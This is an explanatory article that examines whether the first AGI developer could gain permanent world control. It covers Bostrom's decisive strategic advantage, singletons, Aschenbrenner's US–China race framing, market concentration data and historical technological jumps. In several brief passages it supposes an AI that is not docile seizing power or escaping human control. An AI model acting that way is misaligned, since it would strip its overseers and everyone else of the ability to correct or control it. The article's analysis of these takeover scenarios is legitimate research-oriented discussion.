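# Would the First Artificial General Intelligence Take Everything? The Winner-Take-All Argument and Its Evidence

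## What does it mean to say that the first AGI takes everything?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Writers disagree about the exact threshold, but a system would qualify if it could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a research chemist, and then learn a fourth job as quickly as a capable newcomer. A chess program is too narrow to count, however well it plays. According to the winner-take-all argument, whoever first builds AGI will gain an advantage so large that they permanently control everything that follows. The idea began in the 1960s as a remark about machines that design machines. Since 2024, people have mostly used it to argue that the United States should stay ahead of China.

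### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AGI might replace the staff of a weapons laboratory, while a superintelligence might design weapons the staff would never have thought of. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the argument much of its vocabulary, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, slow if it takes years or decades, and moderate if it falls in between. Usage has since changed. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale expects a "slow takeoff" of months to years if language models keep developing as they have, but Bostrom would have called part of that range moderate.

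A project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His historical example, which he calls only vaguely analogous, is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. In theory, it could have threatened to bomb any nuclear programme that another country started, as Bertrand Russell and others urged. It could also have used the bomb to bargain for a United Nations that had no vetoes and that alone held nuclear weapons. No world government resulted, and in 1949 the Soviet Union had a bomb too.

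Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so, but Pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires both. An actor must have the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The choice of definition changes the conclusion about the nuclear case. American proposals for a preventive war never went further than a strategy exercise, so by Pimpale's definition the United States probably had no decisive advantage in those years. By Bostrom's, it may have had one and not used it.

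A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful friendly machine as possible examples. Any singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Its citizens might still elect it, pursue very different goals, and hardly notice it from day to day.

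Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives the example of a dictator whose soldiers and police are all robots built to obey. Such a dictator would have little to fear from coups or popular revolts, which have ended many dictatorships.

### From one machine to rival nations

The oldest part of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need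 ever make" (as reprinted in Gizmodo), provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's version has no competing laboratories. "First" means first in history, and the machine leaves the human race behind. He thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he did not intend this as a warning. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s. As Pimpale recounts, it reached Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, through Vinge. These two did the most to turn it into a claim about winners.

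Bostrom's 2005 note on singletons, a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002, raised the question of world order. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. In one of the routes he described, an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), then uses its superiority to stop others from catching up. He also thought that a good singleton, set up in advance, could prevent one state or group from getting far ahead in this way and harming or dispossessing everyone else. But he worried that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to put pressure on it or to learn from. A badly run state today may lose its people to emigration or fall behind its competitors, and it can look abroad for a model of reform.

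Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) defines a winner-take-all technology as one with which, other things being equal, some local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. He stressed the word "option". The definition leaves open whether anyone will take that option or would behave badly afterwards. It came out of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, held mainly on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and resumed in person in 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's cases involved extremely small leads. In one, a state that has developed working "researchers-on-a-chip", software copies of human minds, is a single day ahead of its rivals. If advanced nanotechnology already exists, the copies might speed themselves up to a hundred thousand times human pace within an hour and to a million times within another, and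 then start work on their own intelligence.

In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), Hanson answered that nearly every new technology makes some people richer than others and a few people poorer, so anyone can describe any of them as a war. He granted that a sudden last breakthrough in brain emulation could make one group enormously rich, if it came when computers were already far cheaper than human workers. In the exchange that he, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected as a book, he had similarly imagined a firm, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so effectively that it could come to dominate most industries. But big winnings are far from world domination. Hanson wrote that anyone who thinks a particular technology leads to total war must "say why this one is different". This is a fair demand, and most of the later literature is an attempt to meet it.

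Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in its chapter on decisive strategic advantage, starts from the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts only days, the first project will very likely finish before a second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together and none will get an overwhelming lead. Bostrom compared these durations with the gaps between the first and second country in six twentieth-century technology races between the superpowers. The gaps ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space, to about sixty months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, which makes them longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

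In a moderate takeoff, a project can win even with a rival close behind. Suppose a system takes nine months to climb from human level to what Bostrom calls the crossover point, after which the system itself contributes most of its further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A second project starts the same climb six months after the first. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, but the follower does not reach crossover until month 15. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, yet the leader has a superintelligence for three months before the follower's rapid growth begins. Bostrom thought this was enough for the leader to disable its competitors and establish a singleton.

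Readers soon raised Hanson's question again. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, includes an alternative view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

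Bostrom's chapter describes a race between "projects", which might be companies, governments, or conceivably a lone programmer. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI developer OpenAI, describes a race between the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. He argued that superintelligence will give whoever leads on it a decisive economic and military advantage, comparable perhaps only with that of nuclear weapons. He thought a lead of one to three years could settle the military balance, and that a few months might be enough if there were a rapid intelligence explosion. He had little hope for a treaty because he expected both governments to realize that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He therefore wanted the democracies to get ahead and stay ahead, by enough that they could use part of the lead to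 work on safety. He thought this lead was not assured, because security at American laboratories was so poor that China could simply steal the key algorithms or the finished models.

Aschenbrenner says that he fears a permanent victory by a dictator because he does not know what the right values are and trusts in competition and the correction of errors. But he wants one alliance to win the race and then enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. That is consistent with his fear only if the winners leave room for others to differ from them, and he can only hope that they will.

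Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, attributes much of the argument's rise in 2024 to *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, which would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz also separates four claims that the national version of the argument often combines, though someone can accept the first and reject the others: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States could gain that advantage soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, that it would be good if it did, and that racing would still be its best choice after rivals had responded.

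The official language is less definite than the essays. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Pimpale sees the same framing in Aschenbrenner's work, but adds that the government had shown no plans to centralise AI development as Aschenbrenner expected. Dominance in AI could also mean just selling most of the world's chips and models, and it need not be permanent. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, goes further. It urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race and also to avert the existential risks that would remain for any winner, though this is an author's opinion and not American policy.

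### Five premises

Put together from these sources, the full argument needs five things to be true.

1. Someone gets there first by a margin that matters.
2. The margin lasts or grows.
3. The leader can turn the margin into power over everyone else.
4. The builder holds that power, and not some other party or the AI itself.
5. Whoever holds the power can make the result permanent.

Some project will always be first, so premise 1 depends on the words "that matters", and a lead can be measured in two ways. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do, or knows, than the follower at the same moment. In Bostrom's twelve-month example, the clock-time lead is six months throughout. The capability lead may be modest for most of the year, but it is enormous at the end, when one project has gone through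 the period of rapid progress and the other has not reached it. People who agree about how many months separate two laboratories can therefore disagree about whether the gap is important.

The main threat to premise 2 is diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through publication, trade, imitation, movement of staff or theft. Bostrom compares followers to cyclists in the leader's slipstream, who have an easier ride unless they drop too far back. A follower in technology may likewise fall too far behind to use the leader's discoveries.

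The argument needs premise 3 because being more capable than others does not automatically make them obey. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the far stronger side failed to get the political result it wanted.

The slogan "the first AGI takes everything" doesn't say who owns the AGI, so premise 4 is easy to overlook. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who decide how it gets used. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers who designed the bomb answered to the US military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they believed was close to takeoff, in which case the company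 that got there first would not be the winner. Grace adds that copies of one AI system might together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different owners around the world would be running them for their own purposes. She calls this the usual outcome for a new technology. If the machine is not docile in Good's sense, the AI holds the power and its builder is among the losers.

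On premise 5, Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Permanent stability is a stronger condition than winning. The American nuclear monopoly looked commanding in 1945, but it ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The conclusion requires all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. A reader who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because the premises support one another. For instance, a leader with a very large capability lead would also find it easier to keep secrets and sabotage rivals.

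### With a jump, without one, and a weaker claim

People who say that the first AGI will take everything may have any of three claims in mind.

In the strong version, all five premises hold because of a sudden jump in progress, called a discontinuity. A discontinuity is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted, often measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Yudkowsky's state with its one-day lead is an example of the strong version. A discontinuity differs from a fast takeoff, which is a quick passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. If AI had already been improving very quickly, it could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months without departing from its earlier trend.

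In the version without a jump, the five premises still hold, but the leader pulls ahead gradually. Its systems speed up its research a little, or its profits pay for more computers, and each small advantage helps produce the next. One can read both Bostrom's twelve-month case and Aschenbrenner's lead of one to three years this way.

In the weak version, whoever is first gains a large advantage, perhaps larger than any country or company has today, but later loses it or has to share it. In Mateusz's examples, the United States might become strong enough to be sure of winning a war against China and all its partners, though with sizable losses, or it might gain a much better bargaining position without being able to dictate terms. Either outcome would change world politics a great deal, but it would not be a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could still resist, bargain and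 rebuild.

A jump is not enough to make a win permanent, though much of the debate since 2008 has treated the question of whether there will be a jump as the question of who wins for good. A jump bears most directly on premise 1. It may open a wide gap, but the gap can close if the method leaks, or if the discovery turns out to be simple to repeat once others know that it works. A government may also take over the project, or the winner may decline to use what it has. The atomic bomb was about as abrupt an advance as weaponry has seen, and the American monopoly on it lasted four years.

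A singleton could also form without a breakthrough by a leader, as in several of Bostrom's routes. Support for a world authority might build up gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. A moral code might spread until it was in everybody's interest to comply with it and help enforce it. Yudkowsky expected a jump, but suggested that if none came, human minds running as software could set up a common constitution and give ultimate control to a majority vote. In an example from Pimpale that is closer to present-day politics, countries might found a joint AI laboratory under a treaty that punished any member for defecting. Their joint leadership would then hold a decisive strategic advantage without anyone having raced ahead.

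## How does this differ from winning an ordinary market?

In business, "winner takes all" means that one firm ends up with most of the sales of a product, as Microsoft did with operating systems for personal computers. Microsoft became very rich, but it did not gain the power to rule people. People who argue about AGI take much of their vocabulary from such cases, including "first mover" and "lock-in", which makes it easy to treat evidence about winning a market as evidence about gaining that power.

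### Why some markets have one winner

A coffee plantation that keeps expanding eventually has to plant on worse land, so its costs rise and other plantations keep a share of the market. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996), the economist W. Brian Arthur contrasts this example with increasing returns, where whatever is ahead tends to get further ahead.

Increasing returns have several causes. One is economies of scale. The first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3, so the seller with the most customers had the lowest cost per copy. An operating system also becomes more useful as more people write software for it, which is a network effect. An airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus planes faces a switching cost if it wants to buy from anyone else. Producers also learn by doing, as they did with supersonic aircraft,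 which improved quickly once the early designs had spent time in the air. Patents can stop others from copying an invention, though Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* (2010) notes that they work much better in some industries than in others.

Arthur had worked out the logic of such markets in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, and buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value for everyone. If a buyer who prefers B would value A at *a* and B at *b* with no adopters, that buyer will still choose A once A's lead exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s* adopters. For example, if B is worth 10 units more and each adopter adds half a unit, the tipping point is a lead of 20. Beyond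 it, every buyer chooses A. Until one technology gets far enough ahead, the lead rises and falls at random, so the order in which early buyers happen to arrive can decide the winner. If popularity instead makes a technology less attractive, say by raising the price of materials, buyers move back to the less popular one and the two share the market.

Arthur's model doesn't guarantee that the better technology wins. It also assumes that no one owns either technology, so a technology can win without any firm winning. Something like this happened with IBM's personal computer, which became the standard in the 1980s. IBM let other companies make clones and ended up with a small share of the proceeds.

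Digital Research's operating system, CP/M, was first in its market and well established by 1979. In 1980 Microsoft made a deal to supply DOS for IBM's new computer. Software companies wrote for DOS because people were buying IBM's machines, and people bought the machines because of the software. DOS came to dominate the market even though computer professionals derided it. Digital Research lost despite having a head start in a market with strong increasing returns. Arthur thought a new product often had to be two or three times better on price, speed or convenience to dislodge a locked-in rival. He also thought lock-in lasts only as long as the wave of technology that produced it, although Microsoft moved its DOS customers to Windows by selling them cheap upgrades.

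Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, found three main ways a firm can benefit from entering a market first. It can keep a technological lead through experience or patents, take scarce assets such as good sites before anyone else, and win customers who later find it hard to switch. But followers can use the pioneer's research, sell to customers the pioneer has already educated, and wait until it is clear which design most buyers want.

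Later evidence weakened the case for going first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1993 study in which Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the histories of firms and found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Other researchers had missed the failures and counted surviving followers as pioneers, which made going first look better than it was. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that being first reduced long-run profits on average. In European mobile telephony, the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman himself concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he accepts that some do in the right circumstances. Rapid technical progress makes success less likely because it gives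 rivals more chances to overtake the leader.

This is good evidence that arriving first is not an advantage in itself. It is weaker evidence about AGI, which, unlike nappies or mobile networks, could help design its successor.

### Profit and control

The two kinds of victory differ on at least five points.

| | Winning a market | Winning in the AGI argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | Profit, with some influence over prices and technical standards | Control over what everyone else may do |
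| How far it reaches | One product or sector, and sometimes its neighbours | Every sector, as well as government and armed force |
| Who can overrule the winner | Courts, regulators, customers and, in the last resort, armies | Nobody |
| Whether new entrants can return | Yes, at a cost, and more easily when the technology changes | Only if the winner lets them |
| How long it lasts | Years or decades | Permanently |

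The power to overrule the winner matters most, because it largely determines whether rivals can enter and how long the winner's position lasts. Apple had only 8 per cent of the personal computer business when Arthur wrote in 1996. Microsoft could hurt Apple by bundling products and cutting prices, and opponents challenged some of these tactics in court. But Microsoft could not forbid Apple to make computers or stop it from entering the telephone market later. A monopolist also needs the state to enforce its patents and contracts, which gives the state leverage over it. The state would lose that leverage over a winner with a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

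Winning a market is different from gaining political control. If one company sold the AI that did every job in the economy, it would have won by far the largest market in history, but a government with a loyal army could still tax it, break it up or nationalise it. Conversely, a state might gain a decisive military advantage from a model that it kept secret and never sold, even though its market share would be zero. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to who could end up with control, unless there is a further argument that commercial dominance would lead to political dominance.

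### Would AGI remove the limit on size?

One candidate for such an argument comes from the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. He notes that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size, even in industries with large economies of scale. He attributes this to the costs of coordinating people, which rise faster than the number of people. Managers have to monitor employees who would rather be doing something else, departments keep information from one another, and ambitious staff put effort into looking productive. Eventually these costs cancel the gains from further growth.

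Most of the costs on Dai's list arise because people want different things. They would almost disappear in a company whose workers were all AGIs trying to do what the chief executive intended. Copies of one system that loyally served the same person would be enough, even without explicit goals written into them. There would then be much less to offset the advantages of size, such as the gain from merging monopolies. If a monopoly engine maker sells to a monopoly car maker, each adds its own markup, which raises the final price so much that both lose sales. A merged company would charge itself only what the engine cost to make, so it could sell more cars at a lower price and still earn more.

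Dai saw no reason why copies of a single AGI wouldn't control the whole economy if output were all that mattered. He thought it quite plausible that some countries would realise this, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. Such a country could out-compete those unwilling to do the same.

Conflicting motives are not the only limit on large organisations. Friedrich Hayek's classic objection to central planning was that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people on the spot, so decisions have to be decentralised. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* supports Dai's case on this point. Patel expects AI firms to preserve what millions of copies learn and spread it instantly throughout the organisation. He adds that once a firm has one outstanding AI engineer, another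 copy will cost pennies.

Although two large costs would fall, other problems could remain. Identical copies are liable to make the same mistake at the same time, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one has found it in all of them. An economy with one mind at the top might also try fewer new ideas than one with many competing firms. Many Western intellectuals once wrongly predicted, on theoretical grounds, that the Soviet planned economy would outperform free markets, which is another reason for caution.

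Even if Dai is right that AGI would let organisations grow much larger, that alone would not produce a single winner. If the United States and China both had comparable AGI, each could run its economy as one enormous firm, and neither would overtake the other by doing so. For one country to dominate, its rivals would have to lack comparable AGI or refuse to use it this way.

Dai's scenario relies on a country refusing to hand its whole economy to one system. A democracy might well refuse, and might grow more slowly as a result. Relatively poor countries still exist, but they lose bargaining power, which could matter a great deal over a long period, and they become easier to threaten. That is closer to the weak version of the winner-take-all claim than to world control, unless the richer country also goes to war or the gap becomes extreme. The argument is best seen as an account of how an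 existing lead could grow. If one side already has far better AI, economies of scale could help it turn that lead into a much larger share of the world economy.

### The AI business in 2025 and 2026

So far AI has not behaved like a market with one winner. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues used data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most models. Between January and December 2025, the number of organisations making models rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. Most of the new model makers released open models, which other firms can run or modify. The group of developers selling closed models stayed small and about the same size, since a frontier model, one of the most capable available, takes a great deal of data,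 expertise and computing power to train. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, the industry analyst Nick Patience counted it in *Edition 15* (2026) of his newsletter as Meta's first frontier model, alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the score for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly a change from two equal firms to five.

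Buyers can get last year's AI ability for very little, but the best available remains expensive. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of models that were state of the art in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by the end of 2025. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years but finds no clear decline for flagship models, largely because "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost much more.

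Open models limit what the leaders can charge. In 2025 they cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet they never reached 30 per cent of the text that Demirer and colleagues tracked. *State of AI* (2026), which draws on 100 trillion tokens (the small units of text by which suppliers charge) of OpenRouter traffic, describes a market in which customers use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for cheap work in bulk. Patience argues that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. This seems right where customers could make do with something much cheaper, since a developer that raises its prices risks losing them. But a supplier with a clearly better model can still charge a premium.

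The leaders change often. On OpenRouter, models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the top share at some point in 2025, and a leading model usually stayed on top for only a few months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed individual models there from 2024 to October 2026. Twelve weeks after its launch period, the typical frontier model had lost half its share of revenue, and after a year it kept about 4 per cent of that share. Newer models from other developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share. A typical model still on sale after a year earned about as much money as before, because the market had grown to twelve times its earlier size.

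These figures overstate how quickly a developer can lose its position. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a particular model from the ability its developer carries into the next one, and that ability loses value much more slowly, by something like 40 to 50 per cent a year. OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to be able to switch, while large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, are absent. Even on OpenRouter, frontier models lost no share of translation work.

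The evidence on whether customers use several models is also mixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 users of chat assistants in which 82 per cent used at least two, though the sample was small and unusually interested in technology. Among businesses, however, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several gave one of them over 90 per cent of their work. Businesses appear to try alternatives and then settle on one, at least until something better comes along.

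OpenAI's experience is a fair test of first-mover advantage. ChatGPT made it the early leader and was still the most widely used assistant in the survey. But in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent less than it had hoped, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had also struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter.

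Some analysts expect customers to become less likely to switch providers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer, because customers build Anthropic's coding tool into the systems they use to test and release software. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats such deep integration as something the company still has to achieve. If Anthropic succeeds, it will have the kind of position Microsoft had in the 1990s, profitable but still vulnerable to a much better product.

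A competitive market does not refute the AGI argument, however, because both its supporters and its critics would expect competition before anyone has pulled far ahead. The record does count against one route to dominance, in which a company first wins the AI market by ordinary commercial means and then uses monopoly profits to outpace all its rivals, since no company has a monopoly as of late 2026.

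### What the share prices mean

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) describes this as the biggest Wall Street debut of all time. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026). Someone might take these valuations as a sign that investors expect one of the companies to end up running the world.

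Investors don't have to expect anything so dramatic to justify these prices. If they value a mature company at 25 times its annual profit, a $1.5 trillion valuation corresponds to $60 billion of profit a year, which Anthropic could earn with $200 billion of revenue and a 30 per cent margin. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. Revenue would have to triple and the margin would have to improve a lot, and the company would need somewhat more profit than this if the growth took many years. This is ambitious, but revenue had just grown by 45 per cent in three months, and Apple already earns more than $60 billion a year as an ordinary business.

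If anything, the price looks low for a serious bet on permanent control. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. A 10 per cent chance of collecting a tenth of that as annual profit would be worth about $25 trillion at the same multiple, before discounting for the wait.

Share prices do not show that investors have considered permanent control and rejected it. A share is valuable only if somebody honours it. A company that nobody could overrule would not have to pay dividends, and a government that seized the company might not compensate its owners. The shares would also be worthless if the AI escaped human control and killed the shareholders. An investor who took these possibilities seriously might still ignore them when deciding what to pay, because owning the stock would not help much if they happened.

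The buyers also did not get control of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust can generally elect a majority of the board. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. The public mostly bought a claim on profits, so if Anthropic ever gained power over everyone else, its outside shareholders would have little say in how it used that power.

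Many investors are not trying to pick a winner. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutions will in effect hold all the large AI companies, and infers that this is unlikely to be a winner-take-all market. That inference is too quick, because investors can buy every company without having a view on how many will succeed. But it does mean that a trillion-dollar price for one developer can reflect optimism about AI as a whole rather than a belief that this developer will beat the others.

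Anthropic plans on the assumption that it could lose. Ortutay reports that it has committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company expects its business to fall behind its rivals' unless it can use AI to build better AI.

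## Does technology, including AI, advance by sudden jumps?

Today's competition between AI developers would be a poor guide to the future if one of them were about to leap far ahead of the others. How seriously to take that possibility depends partly on how often technologies have advanced by sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts searched for historical cases of such jumps to inform this question about AI.

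### Thirty-seven trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports findings on 37 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. The researchers measured each jump by extending the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculating how many years of progress at the old rate the new advance represented. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine reaches 140 when the trend predicts 100, the machine is 40 units ahead, which is a jump of 20 years. If the record had instead been doubling every ten years and the machine reached eight times the predicted value, it would be three doublings, or 30 years, ahead.

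Ten events were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
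| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of a superconductor |

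Five more events were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events differed from the researchers' best guess by at least ten years, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse. She judged which cases were clear, and she expects that more work would change some details but not the broad picture.

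Many famous inventions are missing from both lists. Penicillin caused no visible sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast when it came into wide use. The printing press seems to have started a period of faster growth in the number of books, without an unusual leap at the start.

The 37 trends were far from a random sample. People had suggested many of them because they expected to find a jump, and AI Impacts had offered bounties for good suggestions. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump, and Grace treats that share as an upper limit for technology in general. On average a trend had one such jump per thousand years, though these jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, while all other trends averaged 0.7. The three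 measures that came closest to an activity's value minus its costs had none.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump may begin a period of faster progress to which others can contribute. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero in 1987, and reached about 125 the next year as researchers tried similar materials.

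### A bomb and a ship

The atomic bomb is the most extreme case. One measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, the best ratio rose from about 0.5 to 2, and then the Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500. By 1960 the best ratio was 5 million, according to Grace (2015) in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

A fourfold rise in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings. The bomb therefore arrived about 5,600 years early if the earlier trend was exponential, or about three million years early if it was a straight line. The jump is enormous either way, but its measured size depends heavily on the choice of curve.

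Nuclear weapons look less like a sudden jump when measured by cost. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, and AI Impacts' rough estimates do not show that nuclear weapons were clearly a cheaper source of explosive power than ordinary bombs. The bomb is the group's main supporting example for a theory of why value for money might improve more smoothly than performance. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to reach it would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would jump much less than speed.

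Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on what people expected beforehand. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared her with the biggest British warships. She was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, in this case in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. No ship of any size could have been much further ahead, because the curve reached infinity soon afterwards.

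Shipbuilders did not deliver these, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger by most measures. Brunel had made a huge advance in size, but few customers wanted larger ships. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.

### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that AI would probably follow the usual pattern. He expected that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, someone would build a slightly worse one, which would already have transformed the economy and the military balance. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in a 2021 written exchange with Christiano.

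*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that technology usually advances gradually because nearly all technologies combine many smaller inventions and still work, though less well, when some are missing. Early guns were in several ways worse than crossbows, and they improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Investment incentives also favor gradual progress. Christiano reasoned that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have profitably raised half that sum six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it.

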